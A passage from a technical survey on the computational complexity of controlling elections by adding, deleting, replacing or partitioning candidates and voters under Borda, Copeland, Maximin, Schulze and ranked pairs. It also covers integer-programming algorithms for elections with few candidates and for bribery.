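Ruling out newcomers also never loses a solution. Suppose some set of newcomers works, and let y be the last candidate whom p cannot reach on the resulting path from the successful rival to p. Then y also overtakes p, and p can reach everyone who comes after y. None of these later candidates can lead back to y, because p could then reach y as well. So when the search uses y as the rival, it keeps all of them and finds a path that is at least as short.

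Candidate b wins the 34-voter election before d is registered. For x = a and w = 6, only a is marked. Candidate d does not beat a, so the search finds the path a → d → b and admits d.

If the chair only needs to end p's sole victory, we use margins above w in the first two steps and margins of at least w in the third. The method also covers unlimited adding. Adding is easier than deleting here because the chair can leave out newcomers that are not on the path, but has to use up a deletion on every unwanted candidate.

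### Deleting candidates under ranked pairs

Ranked pairs resists deletion in both forms. In the proof by Parkes and Xia, each element beats c by 4, as before, and each triple now has a registered candidate E. For every element in the triple, there is also a link candidate who could place c above that element:

- c beats the link by 8, and the link beats the element by 6
- the element beats E by 8, and E beats the link by 8

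As long as E runs, the rule first locks in the element's victory over E and E's victory over the link. It then has to skip the link's victory over the element, which would create a cycle, so c gets no path to the element and the element's victory over c stands. Deleting E removes this obstacle for all three elements of the triple, while deleting an element deals with only that one. With nine elements and three deletions, c therefore wins exactly when the deleted triples form an exact cover. For the destructive version, Parkes and Xia again add a candidate d who loses to c by 2 and beats everyone else by a large margin.

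Ranked pairs skips any victory that would complete a cycle, so removing a candidate in that cycle can make the rule accept a victory between two others that it had skipped. Under Schulze's rule, removing a candidate never strengthens a path between two others.

### Maximin: a fast algorithm for adding and deleting together

Adding a candidate to a Maximin election never raises another candidate's worst margin, and deleting one never lowers it. This makes most forms of control by adding or deleting candidates computationally easy. The exception is constructive control with a limit on the number of added candidates, which Faliszewski and colleagues prove NP-complete.

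In this election, p ties with every element and the elements tie with one another, so p and the elements all have a worst margin of 0. Each newcomer loses to p by 2 and beats the three elements of its triple by 2. Adding a newcomer therefore lowers the worst margin of those three elements to −2 and leaves p's at 0, so p wins alone exactly when the triples of the added newcomers together contain all the elements. The limit on newcomers makes the problem difficult, since without it the chair would add them all.

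Without a limit on newcomers, Faliszewski and colleagues can even let the chair delete up to k registered candidates at the same time. Their algorithm tries each of p's margins as a target s for p's worst margin:

1. Start with all registered and potential candidates.
2. Remove everyone against whom p's margin is below s.
3. As long as some rival has a worst margin of at least s, remove that rival.
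4. Accept if the removals include at most k registered candidates. Removing a potential candidate costs nothing, because the chair simply does not admit them.

The removals in step 2 are necessary for p's worst margin to reach s. Those in step 3 are necessary too, because further removals never lower a rival's worst margin. If the removals raise p's worst margin above s, p still wins, and the algorithm also tries that higher value separately.

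Suppose d is not yet registered in the 34-voter election and the chair wants a to win. For s = −2, step 2 removes nobody. The other candidates' worst margins are −6 for b and −8 for c and d, so a wins once the chair admits d. If the chair instead wants c to win, the target s = −4 requires removing b, who beats c by 8. Candidate a's worst margin is then 4, so a must also be removed. The only remaining rival is d, whose worst margin is −8, against c. The targets −8 and 8 also require removing a and b, so the chair needs two deletions.

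Two attacks that are easy separately can be hard to combine. Faliszewski and colleagues describe a version of Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century voting system, in which the voters elect one of themselves. Adding candidates and adding voters are each easy in this version, but doing both at once is NP-hard.

Preventing p from winning under Maximin is easy even if the chair may both add and delete a limited number of candidates. The chair needs to add at most two candidates, a rival who matches or exceeds p's score and one who beats p by enough to keep that score low. The algorithm tries every way of filling these two roles from the registered and potential candidates. For each choice, it deletes the opponents against whom the rival does worst, up to the limit on deletions.

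### Copeland and Borda

Under Copeland and Borda, each opponent contributes separately to a candidate's score. If y joins the election, the change in the difference between x's score and p's depends only on how x and p do against y. As with voters under Borda, the chair can therefore take one rival x at a time and, comparing x with p, add the candidates who help x most or delete those who help x least. This solves destructive control by adding candidates and by deleting candidates in polynomial time. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) reports the same result for Copeland with any α.

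Making p win is again hard, because p has to get ahead of all rivals at once. For Copeland, suppose that p and nine candidates representing elements start tied, far ahead of everyone else. Each added candidate beats the three elements of its triple and loses to all other registered candidates, so it gives a point to p but not to those three elements. With three added candidates, p wins alone only if the triples form an exact cover. Constructive control by deleting candidates is also NP-complete.

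The difficulty of control by adding an unlimited number of candidates depends on α, the value of a tie. Faliszewski and colleagues note that it is easy for α = 0 and α = 1, where every newcomer gives p either a full point or nothing. The chair can leave out newcomers who give p nothing, since their absence never raises a rival's score. The others give each rival at most one point, so adding them never puts p further behind a registered rival. If one of these newcomers would tie with p or beat p overall, the chair removes that newcomer and checks again. Removing other newcomers instead would not help, because it would not improve p's score relative to this one's.

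If α lies strictly between 0 and 1, an added candidate who ties with p can help p against some rivals and hurt p against others. Faliszewski and others proved in an earlier study of Copeland voting that the problem is NP-complete for rational α in this range.

We can compare Borda scores by comparing the sums of the candidates' margins. Suppose that p and each of nine elements beat a weak candidate z by 100, and that a rival r beats z by 92. Each newcomer beats p by 2 and the three elements of its triple by 10, and all other pairs tie. If t newcomers enter, p's sum is 100 − 2t, so p stays ahead of r only if t is at most 3. An element in no chosen triple has a sum of 100, which is at least p's, while an element in one or more chosen triples has at most 90. Therefore, p can win alone only if the chair finds at most three triples that cover all nine elements, which must be an exact cover. The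 proof works with or without an official limit on the number of newcomers, because r already limits it.

For deletion under Borda, each triple has a registered candidate who loses to its three elements by 2 and ties with p. Candidate p beats z by 106, and an element in f triples beats z by 106 − 2f, so the margins of p and of each element initially sum to 106. Deleting a triple's candidate puts three elements behind p, while deleting an element removes only that element. Deleting z does not help, because p's sum drops to 0 and no element's sum can fall below that. With three deletions for nine elements, the chair again needs an exact cover.

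### Replacing candidates

Requiring the chair to make an exact number of changes can block an attack, as it can with voters. Maushagen and colleagues illustrate this for adding candidates. Suppose d beats p by 2, p beats a by 4 and a beats d by 4. Adding a makes p the Schulze winner, but the attack may fail if the chair must also add b, who beats p by 6.

Replacement is still at least as hard as deletion under all five rules. A candidate whom everyone ranks last never affects who wins among the others, so if the pool contains only such candidates, replacing somebody has the same effect as deleting them. Loreggia and others used this observation for constructive control, and Maushagen and colleagues applied it to Schulze and ranked pairs. Constructive replacement is therefore NP-complete for these two rules, and also for Copeland and Borda. Destructive replacement is NP-complete for ranked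 pairs. Maushagen and colleagues leave the destructive problem open for Schulze, but the set cover reduction shows that it is NP-complete too.

Deleting candidates is easy under Maximin, so the hardness proof for replacing candidates has to start from limited adding. We make one more copy of each element than the number of allowed replacements, and include enough bottom-ranked registered candidates for the chair to remove. The chair cannot delete every copy of any element, so p can still win only if the triples of the added candidates together contain every element.

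Preventing p from winning by replacing candidates remains easy for Maximin, Copeland and Borda. Under Copeland and Borda, the chair replaces the registered candidates who help the chosen rival least with the newcomers who help most. Under Maximin, the algorithm fixes the rival, the opponent who keeps p's score low, and a target for the rival's worst margin. It then counts the registered candidates who must leave and checks whether the pool has enough harmless candidates to replace them.

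### The five rules compared

As before, any limit on the number of candidates added or removed can grow with the size of the election. The two destructive entries for Schulze rely on the unpublished arguments above. In 2024, Maushagen and colleagues listed destructive control by deleting candidates as solvable in polynomial time in the nonunique-winner model, and the other destructive cases as open.

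| Rule | Make p win: add up to k | Make p win: add without limit | Make p win: delete | Make p win: replace | Stop p: add | Stop p: delete or replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | P | P |
| Copeland | NP-complete | P for α = 0 and α = 1, otherwise NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | P | P |
| Maximin | NP-complete | P | P | NP-complete | P | P |
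| Schulze | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | P (unpublished) | NP-complete (unpublished) |
| Ranked pairs, fixed tie order | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

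## Deciding whether a two-round split can change the winner

Instead of adding or removing candidates or voters, a chair can hold the election in two rounds and choose how to split them for the first. The chair may choose any split, with no limit on how many go in each group. With 34 voters, there are about 8.6 billion ways to form two groups.

### Three splits and two tie rules

All three kinds of split end in a final in which every voter takes part.

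- **Partition of candidates:** one group of candidates holds a first round, and its winners join the remaining candidates, who go straight to the final.
- **Runoff partition of candidates:** both groups of candidates hold a first round, and the winners of each meet in the final.
- **Partition of voters:** each group of voters holds its own first round with all the candidates, and the winners of each meet in the final.

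A first round can end in a tie. Under the ties-promote rule, all tied winners advance. Under the ties-eliminate rule, a candidate advances only as the sole winner of their group, so a group may have no finalist. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick ignored first-round ties in 1992, and Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe later introduced both rules.

Partition of voters models gerrymandering, but it ignores geography and allows groups of very different sizes. Maushagen and Rothe's *Complexity of Control by Partitioning Veto and Maximin Elections* (2016) therefore recommends also studying versions that account for geography and keep the groups similar in size.

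In the 34-voter election, suppose a, b and c compete in a first round while d, who came last under Borda, goes straight to the final. Candidate b beats a by 2 and c by 8, so b advances and then loses to d by 6. The split therefore makes d the winner under every Condorcet-consistent rule. A runoff partition gives the same result, since d is alone in the other group.

The tie rule matters if a, b and d compete in the first round under Copeland and c goes straight to the final. Each of the three has one victory, so they tie. If ties promote, all four candidates meet in the final, and a and b tie as before. If ties eliminate, c is the only finalist and wins.

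### Why a Condorcet winner is safe in one kind of split only

Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, a Condorcet winner wins any group of candidates they are in and then the final, so no partition of the candidates can make them lose.

When the chair splits the voters, each group has its own margins. Suppose two voters rank p > w > d, two rank d > w > p, and two rank w > p > d. Candidate w beats both rivals by four votes to two. The chair puts the two p > w > d voters in one group and the two d > w > p voters in the other, and adds one of the remaining voters to each. In the first group, p beats w by two to one and d by three to none. In the second, d beats both rivals by two to one. So p and d advance, and p wins the final by four to two, even though w would have beaten either finalist.

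### Stopping p by splitting the candidates

Menton and Singh give a very short algorithm for Schulze. If ties eliminate, the chair looks for a candidate a who beats or ties with p head to head, and puts only a and p in a first round. This eliminates p, who either loses to a or ties with a. If no such a exists, p is the Condorcet winner and the attack is impossible.

If ties promote and the chair wants to keep p from being even a joint winner, the chair needs a candidate a who beats p head-to-head, not one who only ties with p. If no candidate beats p, then p is undefeated in every group of candidates, and Schulze's rule always makes an undefeated candidate at least a joint winner. Menton and Singh note that the method also works for Maximin, ranked pairs and Copeland with α = 1. For ranked pairs, the tie-breaking order decides any head-to-head tie.

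For other values of α, and for Borda, p may lose in a larger group without losing to anyone head to head. The chair can then try each rival x in turn, grouping p and x with every candidate against whom x does better than p. This also takes polynomial time. For Maximin, Maushagen and Rothe showed in 2016 that the destructive candidate splits are easy under both tie rules.

### Making p win by splitting the candidates

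The constructive problem is harder because p's strongest opponents must all lose to a candidate p can beat. Menton and Singh state that it is NP-complete for Schulze, for both candidate splits and both tie rules. In their reductions from 3SAT, a helper candidate a must eliminate p's opponents in the first round, which is supposed to require a satisfying assignment.

The printed constructions let the chair succeed even when the formula has no satisfying assignment. In the version where ties promote, the candidates meant to prevent a variable from being both true and false only tie with p, so the chair can leave them all in p's group and p becomes a joint winner.

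The result itself is correct. The following repair, which does not come from a published paper, handles the case where ties promote. The election has candidates p, a and d, one candidate for each clause, and candidates T, F and x for each variable:

- a beats d by 6, and d beats every T and F by 6
- every T and F beats the clauses it satisfies by 4
- for each variable, x beats F, F beats T and T beats a, all by 4, while a beats x by 2
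- d, every clause and every x beat p by 8, while p beats a and every T and F by 2

All other pairs tie. Candidate p cannot win a round that includes anyone who beats p by 8, so all these opponents must be in the other group and lose there. For d to lose, a must be in that group. A clause loses only if the group contains a T or F that satisfies it. An x loses only if its T and F are not both in the group, because together they give x a path of strength 4 to a. The T and F candidates in the group therefore describe a satisfying assignment. With such a group, a is its only winner in the first round, and p beats everyone in the final.

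If tied first-round winners are all eliminated, p's opponents could eliminate one another by tying. Staggering the margins prevents this, because one opponent then always wins a failed first round alone.

For ranked pairs, Maushagen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, most partition cases were still unsolved. We can settle the constructive candidate splits by adapting an election from the section on adding candidates, though this argument is also unpublished. In the destructive proof for unlimited adding, c wins if the chosen triple candidates form an exact cover, and d wins otherwise. We add a candidate p who beats c and the triple candidates but loses to everyone else by 10. For p to win, all the candidates who beat p must lose in the other group, so c has to win there. The chair can arrange this if and only if an exact cover exists, so the problem is NP-complete.

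Maushagen and Rothe, in *The Last Voting Rule Is Home* (2020), prove the same for Maximin, with one reduction for both candidate splits and both tie rules. They reduce from the problem of choosing variables so that each clause contains exactly one of them. Candidate p needs a candidate d to win the first round, which requires at least one variable from every clause in d's group. If d's group has two variables from the same clause, p's group lacks the candidates who would have kept one of p's rivals from outscoring p. The chair must therefore put exactly one variable from each clause in d's group.

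Constructive control by splitting the candidates is also NP-complete for Copeland and Borda. Faliszewski and others showed this for Copeland in their study of Llull and Copeland voting. Neveling and Rothe (2021) settled the last open cases for Borda in *Control complexity in Borda elections*.

### Splitting the voters

Partition of voters is NP-complete for Schulze, Maximin, Copeland and Borda, whether the chair wants p to win or to lose. Maushagen and Rothe's 2020 proof for Maximin shows how even a Condorcet winner w can depend on an exact cover. A smaller election in the same style, also unpublished, works for Schulze, Maximin and Copeland together when ties promote. Take nine elements and n triples, and let B stand for all the elements in a fixed order:

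| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | w > p > B > d |
| n − 3 | w > d > B > p |
| 3 | w > B > p > d |
| 2 | p > w > d > B |
| 2 | d > w > p > B |
| 1 for each triple | the other six elements > p > d > w > the triple |

Candidate w beats every other candidate, so w wins if it reaches the final. It does so if voters who rank w first make up at least half of either group. There are n + 2 such voters and n + 4 others, so to stop w, the chair must split the voters so that the others outnumber w's supporters by exactly one in each group.

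A rival can then beat w in a group only if all the other voters in that group rank the rival above w. The two voters with p first rank only p above w, and the two with d first rank only d above w, so these pairs must go to different groups. Candidate w still advances unless p beats every other candidate in the group with the first pair and d beats every other candidate in the group with the second.

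For d to beat p in the second group, at least three triple voters have to join the first group. For p to beat every element in the first group, each element has to be in at least one of the joining voters' triples if three join, and in at least two if four join. The split meets both requirements only if exactly three triple voters join and their triples form an exact cover. Then p and d reach the final and p wins it, so the same election proves that making p win and preventing w from winning are both hard.

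If a tie eliminates all the tied winners, w must win a group alone to advance. Maushagen and Rothe adapt their own election to this rule by adding a ballot that ranks w first.

The result for Borda differs from the one for adding or deleting voters, where preventing p from winning is easy because the chair can consider one rival at a time. Under the ties-eliminate rule, at most two candidates reach the final, and the majority between them decides the winner. A rival who would beat p in the final may still trail several others on points, so the chair has to find a group of voters in which this rival finishes ahead of everyone.

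The following results hold for both tie rules and, for candidates, with or without a runoff.

| Rule | Make p win: split candidates | Stop p: split candidates | Make p win or stop p: split voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Copeland | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Maximin | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Schulze | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Ranked pairs, fixed tie order | NP-complete (unpublished) | P | apparently open |

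### Different attacks that succeed on the same elections

The 22 standard cases of control become 44 types if we count the unique-winner and nonunique-winner models separately, and 24 of these are splits. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton discovered in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (2012) that some of these splits are the same problem under every voting rule, so researchers who had studied them separately had duplicated work.

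Suppose the chair wants to keep p from winning by splitting the candidates, and ties eliminate. With or without a runoff, and in either winner model, the chair can succeed exactly when some group of candidates contains p but does not have p as its sole winner. If such a group exists, the chair can make it a first-round group, which eliminates p. Conversely, if a split succeeds, p was not the sole winner of either its first-round group or the final, and the candidates in that contest form such a group.

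These four types all coincide, which gives six pairs. The two destructive candidate splits in the nonunique-winner model also coincide when ties promote, which gives a seventh. Both of these splits can succeed exactly when there is some group in which p is not a winner, even jointly.

Carleton and others proved in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (2022) that no other pairs of control types coincide under every rule. Additional pairs can coincide under particular rules, and the researchers found fifteen under approval and veto voting. To show that two types differ, they searched case by case, sometimes by computer, for an election where one attack succeeds and the other fails.

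In June 2026, Chavrimootoo and colleagues published general conditions that replace many of these searches. For example, no constructive type coincides with a destructive type under any rule. In an election with one voter and p as the only candidate, no attack can change the result, so the constructive attack succeeds if p wins and the destructive one succeeds if p does not. They also proved that the two winner models coincide for adding or deleting candidates or voters exactly when the rule never elects more than one candidate. For splits, they still relied largely on computer searches.

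Only 322 of the 946 pairs of control types can be compared, because the types in the other pairs take different inputs. Under Schulze, 16 of the 322 pairs coincide, 304 differ, and the exact relationship is unsettled for the other two. Nine of the 16 are specific to Schulze. They arise because a destructive candidate split, in the unique-winner model when ties promote, succeeds if p is not the Condorcet winner, which is also the condition for the four types where ties eliminate.

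The new part of this proof concerns a candidate p who loses to nobody head to head but ties with some candidate q. The chair sends q straight to the final, or puts q alone in one group if there is a runoff, and the other candidates compete in a first round. Candidate p advances, and the only others who can advance from that round are candidates who tie with p. Every other finalist therefore ties with p, so p cannot be the sole winner.

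In the nonunique-winner model, p would still count as a winner of that final. The two destructive candidate splits with promoted ties therefore remain separate from the other six and succeed only if somebody beats p.

Ranked pairs with a fixed tie order always elects a single winner, so the winner model and the first-round tie rule make no difference. It therefore has 62 coinciding pairs, far more than Schulze.

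## Solving these problems when there are few candidates: Borda, Maximin and Copeland

The hardness proofs in the last four sections need many candidates because they use a separate candidate for each element of a set, clause of a formula or node of a graph. In an election with four candidates, a chair who wants to add voters only has to decide how many to take from each of the 24 vote types. Integer programming can find suitable numbers without trying every combination.

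### Attacks as integer programs

An integer program is a list of linear inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Faliszewski and colleagues write one for a chair who may add, delete and bribe voters in the same attack. Let n(r) be the number of registered voters with ranking r, and w(r) the number of voters with that ranking in the pool. There are three kinds of unknowns:

- add(r) is the number of pool voters with ranking r whom the chair admits.
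- del(r) is the number of registered voters with ranking r whom the chair removes.
- change(r, s) is the number of voters with ranking r who end up casting ranking s, so change(r, r) counts those who keep their ballots.

None of these numbers can be negative, and they must meet four conditions:

- For every r, add(r) ≤ w(r) and del(r) ≤ n(r).
- All the add(r) together stay within the limit on added voters, and all the del(r) within the limit on deleted voters.
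- For every r, the numbers change(r, s) sum to n(r) + add(r) − del(r).
- The numbers change(r, s) with r ≠ s sum to at most the limit on bribed voters.

The final election has N(s) ballots with ranking s, where N(s) is the sum of change(r, s) over all r. The remaining step, the only one that depends on the voting rule, is to express p's victory as inequalities in these N(s).

With j candidates, this program has 2 · j! + (j!)² unknowns, which is 48 for three candidates, 624 for four and 14,640 for five. Simpler attacks need fewer unknowns, and j! are enough if the chair can only add voters. For manipulation, Yang (2014), in *Election Attacks with Few Candidates*, uses one unknown per ranking for the number of manipulators who cast it, and requires these numbers to sum to the size of the coalition. If the chair has to replace voters, we can add an equation setting the number of added voters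 equal to the number deleted.

Integer programming is NP-complete, so translating an attack into an integer program does not by itself make it easy. But Lenstra proved in 1983 that integer programs with any fixed number of unknowns can be solved in polynomial time, a result so strong that Hemaspaandra and colleagues say it seems intuitively false.

*Combinatorial n-fold Integer Programming and Applications* (Knop, Koutecký and Mnich, 2017) outlines how Lenstra's algorithm works. The inequalities enclose a region in a space with one dimension per unknown. If the region's volume is large enough, it must contain a point whose coordinates are all whole numbers. Otherwise the region is flat in some direction, and all its whole-number points lie on a few parallel slices. The algorithm then repeats the test on each slice, which has one dimension fewer. The number of slices depends only on the number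 of unknowns, d. In an improved version by Kannan, the number of steps is d^O(d) times the size of the program.

The number of voters hardly affects that size, because it enters only through numbers such as n(r), and having a thousand times as many voters adds only about three digits to each. Since d depends only on the number of candidates, the attack problem is fixed-parameter tractable if we can express p's victory in this form.

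### Borda: one program

Under Borda, p wins alone if, for every rival q, the ballots give p more points than q in total. Each ballot with ranking s contributes a fixed difference between p's points and q's, so the condition is a single linear inequality per rival:

the sum over all s of (p's points from s − q's points from s) · N(s) > 0.

For example, suppose four voters rank a > b > c, three rank b > c > a and two rank c > a > b. The pool contains three voters with b > a > c and two with c > b > a. The chair wants b to win alone and may add up to two voters. Let x be the number of added voters with b > a > c and y the number with c > b > a. Then x ≤ 3, y ≤ 2 and x + y ≤ 2.

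Candidates a and b start with 10 points each, and c with 7. Every added voter gives b one point more than a, so b overtakes a if x + y > 0. To stay ahead of c, b also needs 3 + 2x − y > 0. Adding one voter of either type is therefore enough.

### Maximin: one program for each guess of the worst opponents

A Maximin score is the smallest of several numbers, so we cannot compare two scores with a single linear inequality. Faliszewski and colleagues solve this by guessing each candidate's worst opponent in the final election. For each guess, they write a program in which some inequalities ensure that the guess is right and others compare p's score with its rivals' scores. With j candidates there are (j − 1)ʲ guesses, and p can win if at least one of the programs has a solution.

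In the nine-voter example, the support in each contest after adding x and y voters is as follows:

| Contest | Voters for the first candidate | Voters for the second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 6 | 3 + x + y |
| a against c | 4 + x | 5 + y |
| b against c | 7 + x | 2 + y |

Counted in voters, the initial Maximin scores are 4 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c, so a wins. Suppose we guess that the worst opponents remain the same as at the start: c for a, a for b, and b for c. Besides the limits on x and y, the program then has five inequalities:

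- 4 + x ≤ 6, so that c is a's worst opponent
- 3 + x + y ≤ 7 + x, so that a is b's worst opponent
- 2 + y ≤ 5 + y, so that b is c's worst opponent
- 3 + x + y > 4 + x, so that b scores higher than a
- 3 + x + y > 2 + y, so that b scores higher than c

The fourth inequality simplifies to y > 1. The chair therefore has to add both c > b > a voters, which uses up the budget and leaves x = 0. The scores become 4 for a, 5 for b and 4 for c, so b wins alone.

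Adding two b > a > c voters instead does not work, even though they rank b first. They support b against a, but they also support a against c, which was a's weakest contest. Candidate a now beats both rivals by 6 votes to 5 and still wins. The c > b > a voters help b against a just as much without helping a against c.

The other seven guesses have no solution. Candidate a cannot be c's worst opponent, because 5 + y is always larger than 2 + y, which rules out four guesses. For c to be b's worst opponent, y would have to be at least 4, which rules out two more. In the last guess, b is a's worst opponent, so a's score is 6 and b would need more than three additional voters to exceed it.

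If b only has to be among the winners, the fourth and fifth inequalities become ≥ instead of >. One c > b > a voter is then enough, since a and b tie at 4.

### Copeland: one program for each table of results

Copeland scores depend on who wins each contest, not by how much. Here the guess is a table that records each contest as a victory, a defeat or a tie. There are 3³ = 27 tables with three candidates, 3⁶ = 729 with four, and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 with five. We keep the tables in which p wins the election, and for each one a program checks whether the attack can produce it. The program has one inequality for each contest with a winner and one equation for each tie.

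In the example, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, so all three tie for first place. With two additional voters, b still loses to a, so no suitable table has a solution. With three, b can tie with a. Consider the table in which b ties with a, b beats c, and c beats a:

- 3 + x + y = 6
- 7 + x > 2 + y
- 5 + y > 4 + x

The program has the solution x = 1 and y = 2. Candidate b then has 1 + α points, c has 1 and a has α, so b wins alone if α > 0. If α = 0, the chair can use x = 2 and y = 1 instead. Then a and c also tie their head-to-head contest, so b has the only victory and wins alone.

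The value of α determines which tables make p win, but it does not appear in the inequalities, so the method works for every rational α. In *Copeland Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2007) extended earlier fixed-parameter results for α = 0 and α = 1 in this way. They note that the group stage of the football World Cup is essentially a Copeland election with α = ⅓, since a draw earns one point and a win earns three.

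For all three rules, the same programs also solve the destructive problems, if we run them once for each rival of p.

### Splitting the voters and changing the candidates

When the chair splits the voters into two first-round groups, one unknown per ranking is again enough, because if x(r) voters with ranking r go to the first group, the other n(r) − x(r) go to the second. We now make a guess for each group. For Copeland with four candidates, there are 729² = 531,441 pairs of tables, and each pair determines who reaches the final. For Maximin, there are 81² = 6,561 pairs of guesses about the worst opponents, but these do not determine who has the highest score. We therefore also guess the winners of each group and add inequalities that hold only if this guess is correct, and we do the same for Borda. Since all voters vote in the final and their ballots are known, we can compute its winner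 directly. We need an integer program only for guesses under which p wins the final.

If ties promote, Yang's proof covers all pairs of disjoint sets of first-round winners, but it also needs to cover overlapping sets, since the same candidate can win both groups. This adds cases, but their number still depends only on j.

Attacks on the list of candidates need no integer program, because the ballots do not change. If there are j candidates, including those in the pool, at most 2ʲ sets of candidates can take part, or 2ʲ⁻¹ if p must be included. The chair can go through these sets, discard those that exceed the budget and compute the winner for each remaining set. With ten candidates there are 512 sets that contain p, and with twenty about half a million. The same search works for replacing candidates, and also for splitting them, because choosing one set determines the split.

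This works for any rule whose winner is easy to compute, including Schulze and ranked pairs with a fixed tie order. It also works for the version of ranked pairs that considers every tie order, since the number of orders depends only on the number of candidates. For an attack on both candidates and voters, Faliszewski and colleagues run the integer programs separately for each set of candidates.

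### A general theorem for all five rules

Yang's theorem replaces these separate constructions with a single one. The theorem concerns generalized scoring rules, a class that Xia and Conitzer introduced in 2008. Such a rule converts each ballot into a list of k numbers and adds the lists entry by entry to get k totals. It then chooses the winner using only the order of the totals, including any ties.

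For Borda, the k numbers are the points that the ballot gives to each candidate. For the other four rules, we can use one number for each ordered pair of candidates, which is 1 if the ballot ranks the first above the second and 0 otherwise. The total for the pair (a, b) is then the number of voters who prefer a to b. We can compare these totals to find who wins each contest, for Copeland, and whose worst result is best, for Maximin. We can also use them to sort the contests by margin, which is enough for ranked pairs with a fixed tie order, and to find which of two paths is stronger, which is enough for Schulze.

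There are at most 3^(k(k−1)/2) patterns of comparisons between k totals. For each pattern that makes p win, Yang writes one integer program. Manipulation, bribery and all 22 standard forms of control are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates if k depends only on that number and the lists and the winner can be computed in FPT time.

Yang's published summary lists all five rules. The full version with the proofs leaves out Schulze, but Schulze meets the conditions for the reason just given. According to Yang, Xia independently announced a similar theorem, which did not include splitting the voters.

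The general method has to consider many more cases than the methods for individual rules. With four candidates there are 12 ordered pairs, so Yang's bound is 3⁶⁶, or about 3 · 10³¹ patterns. Most of them contradict themselves, for example by ranking one total above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Others ignore the fact that the margin of b over a is the negative of the margin of a over b. If we count only the patterns that an election can actually produce, the numbers are much smaller:

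| Guess | Three candidates | Four candidates | Five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, no guess necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximin, worst opponents | 8 | 81 | 1,024 |
| Copeland, results of all contests | 27 | 729 | 59,049 |
| Order of all margins, enough for any of the four Condorcet-consistent rules | 147 | 423,857 | about 148 billion |

Running Lenstra's algorithm for each guess is also slow. With j! unknowns, the bound d^O(d) becomes (j!)^O(j!), which is doubly exponential in j because the exponent j! grows exponentially. Faliszewski and colleagues warn that their algorithms would be hard to use in practice, and recommend designing a separate algorithm for a particular attack. They regard their theorem mainly as evidence that nobody will be able to prove these problems W[1]-hard for this parameter.

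### Single-exponential algorithms

Besides having a long running time, counting voters by type makes it hard to handle a different price for each voter, because it treats voters with the same ranking as interchangeable. Bredereck and others included both problems in a list of nine research challenges they published in 2014. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich (2018), in *Voting and Bribing in Single-Exponential Time*, solve them for many rules with a different kind of integer program.

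They study a general problem in which the briber pays for each exchange of two neighbouring candidates on a ballot. There can also be a one-time price for influencing a voter at all, and prices for bringing voters into the election or keeping them out. Each voter can have different prices. Suitable prices turn this into the problems from earlier sections:

- For ordinary bribery, exchanges are free and influencing a voter costs 1.
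- For manipulation, influencing a member of the coalition is free and influencing anyone else is prohibitively expensive.
- For control by adding or deleting voters, ballots cannot change, and each added or deleted voter costs 1.

The general problem also includes swap bribery, in which the briber pays only for exchanges. An earlier algorithm by Dorn and Schlotter solved swap bribery only when all voters charged the same prices, and it took doubly exponential time.

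The new program has a block of unknowns for each voter. Within a block, one unknown per candidate gives the candidate's position on the final ballot, and one unknown per ordered pair is 1 if the ballot ranks the first candidate above the second. A block needs only about j² unknowns to describe a ballot, instead of one for each of the j! rankings. Local inequalities concern a single block and have the same form in every block, for example requiring that no two candidates share a position. Global inequalities add up the same expression over all blocks, for example requiring that more voters rank p above q than q above p.

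Programs with this structure are called n-fold integer programs. Their number of unknowns grows with the number of voters, which would make Lenstra's algorithm too slow, but Hemmecke, Onn and Romanchuk published an algorithm in 2013 that uses the structure. It starts from some solution and improves it step by step. If a solution can be improved, some improvement changes only a few unknowns, and dynamic programming can find it. The exponential part of the running time depends only on the size of a block and the number of global inequalities.

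For j candidates and n voters, leaving aside a factor for the length of the prices, Knop and colleagues obtain these running times:

| Rules | Running time |
|---|---|
| Borda and other scoring rules that give at most j points per vote; Copeland and every other Condorcet-consistent rule that depends only on who beats whom; SP-AV | 2^O(j⁶ log j) · n³ |
| Maximin, Bucklin, fallback | 2^O(j⁶ log j) · n⁴ |
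| Kemeny | 2^O((j!)⁶ log j) · n³ |

SP-AV, Bucklin and fallback count how many voters approve of a candidate or place them near the top of the ballot. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees most with the ballots, and its running time is not single-exponential. The running time for Maximin has an extra factor of n because the algorithm also guesses a score B that p must reach and every rival must stay below. The journal version, *Voting and bribing in single-exponential time* (2020), covers the same rules, and neither version mentions Schulze or ranked pairs.

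If we ignore the constants hidden in the exponents, the old bound for adding voters with j candidates is (j!)^(j!) and the new one is j^(j⁶), which is smaller only when there are nine or more candidates. At nine candidates, both bounds are already far more steps than any computer could run, so for small elections the main advantage of the new method is that every voter can have different prices.

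The 2017 paper by Knop and colleagues improves both the exponent and the dependence on the number of voters. Its program has one block for each group of voters who share the same ranking and the same prices, and the unknowns in a block are the numbers of these voters who end up with each ranking. A block again has j! unknowns, but its only local condition is that they sum to the size of the group. The running time for programs of this form has the number of unknowns per block in the base and only the number of global inequalities in the exponent.

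With T groups, swap bribery then takes j^O(j²) · T³ steps for Borda and j^O(j⁴) · T³ for Copeland, times a factor that grows only with the logarithms of the number of voters and the highest price. Ignoring the hidden constants, j^(j²) is about four billion for four candidates, whereas j^(j⁶) has nearly 2,500 digits. *An Algorithmic Theory of Integer Programming* (2019) later gave a strongly polynomial algorithm for n-fold programs, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how large the input numbers are. This result also applies to bribery.

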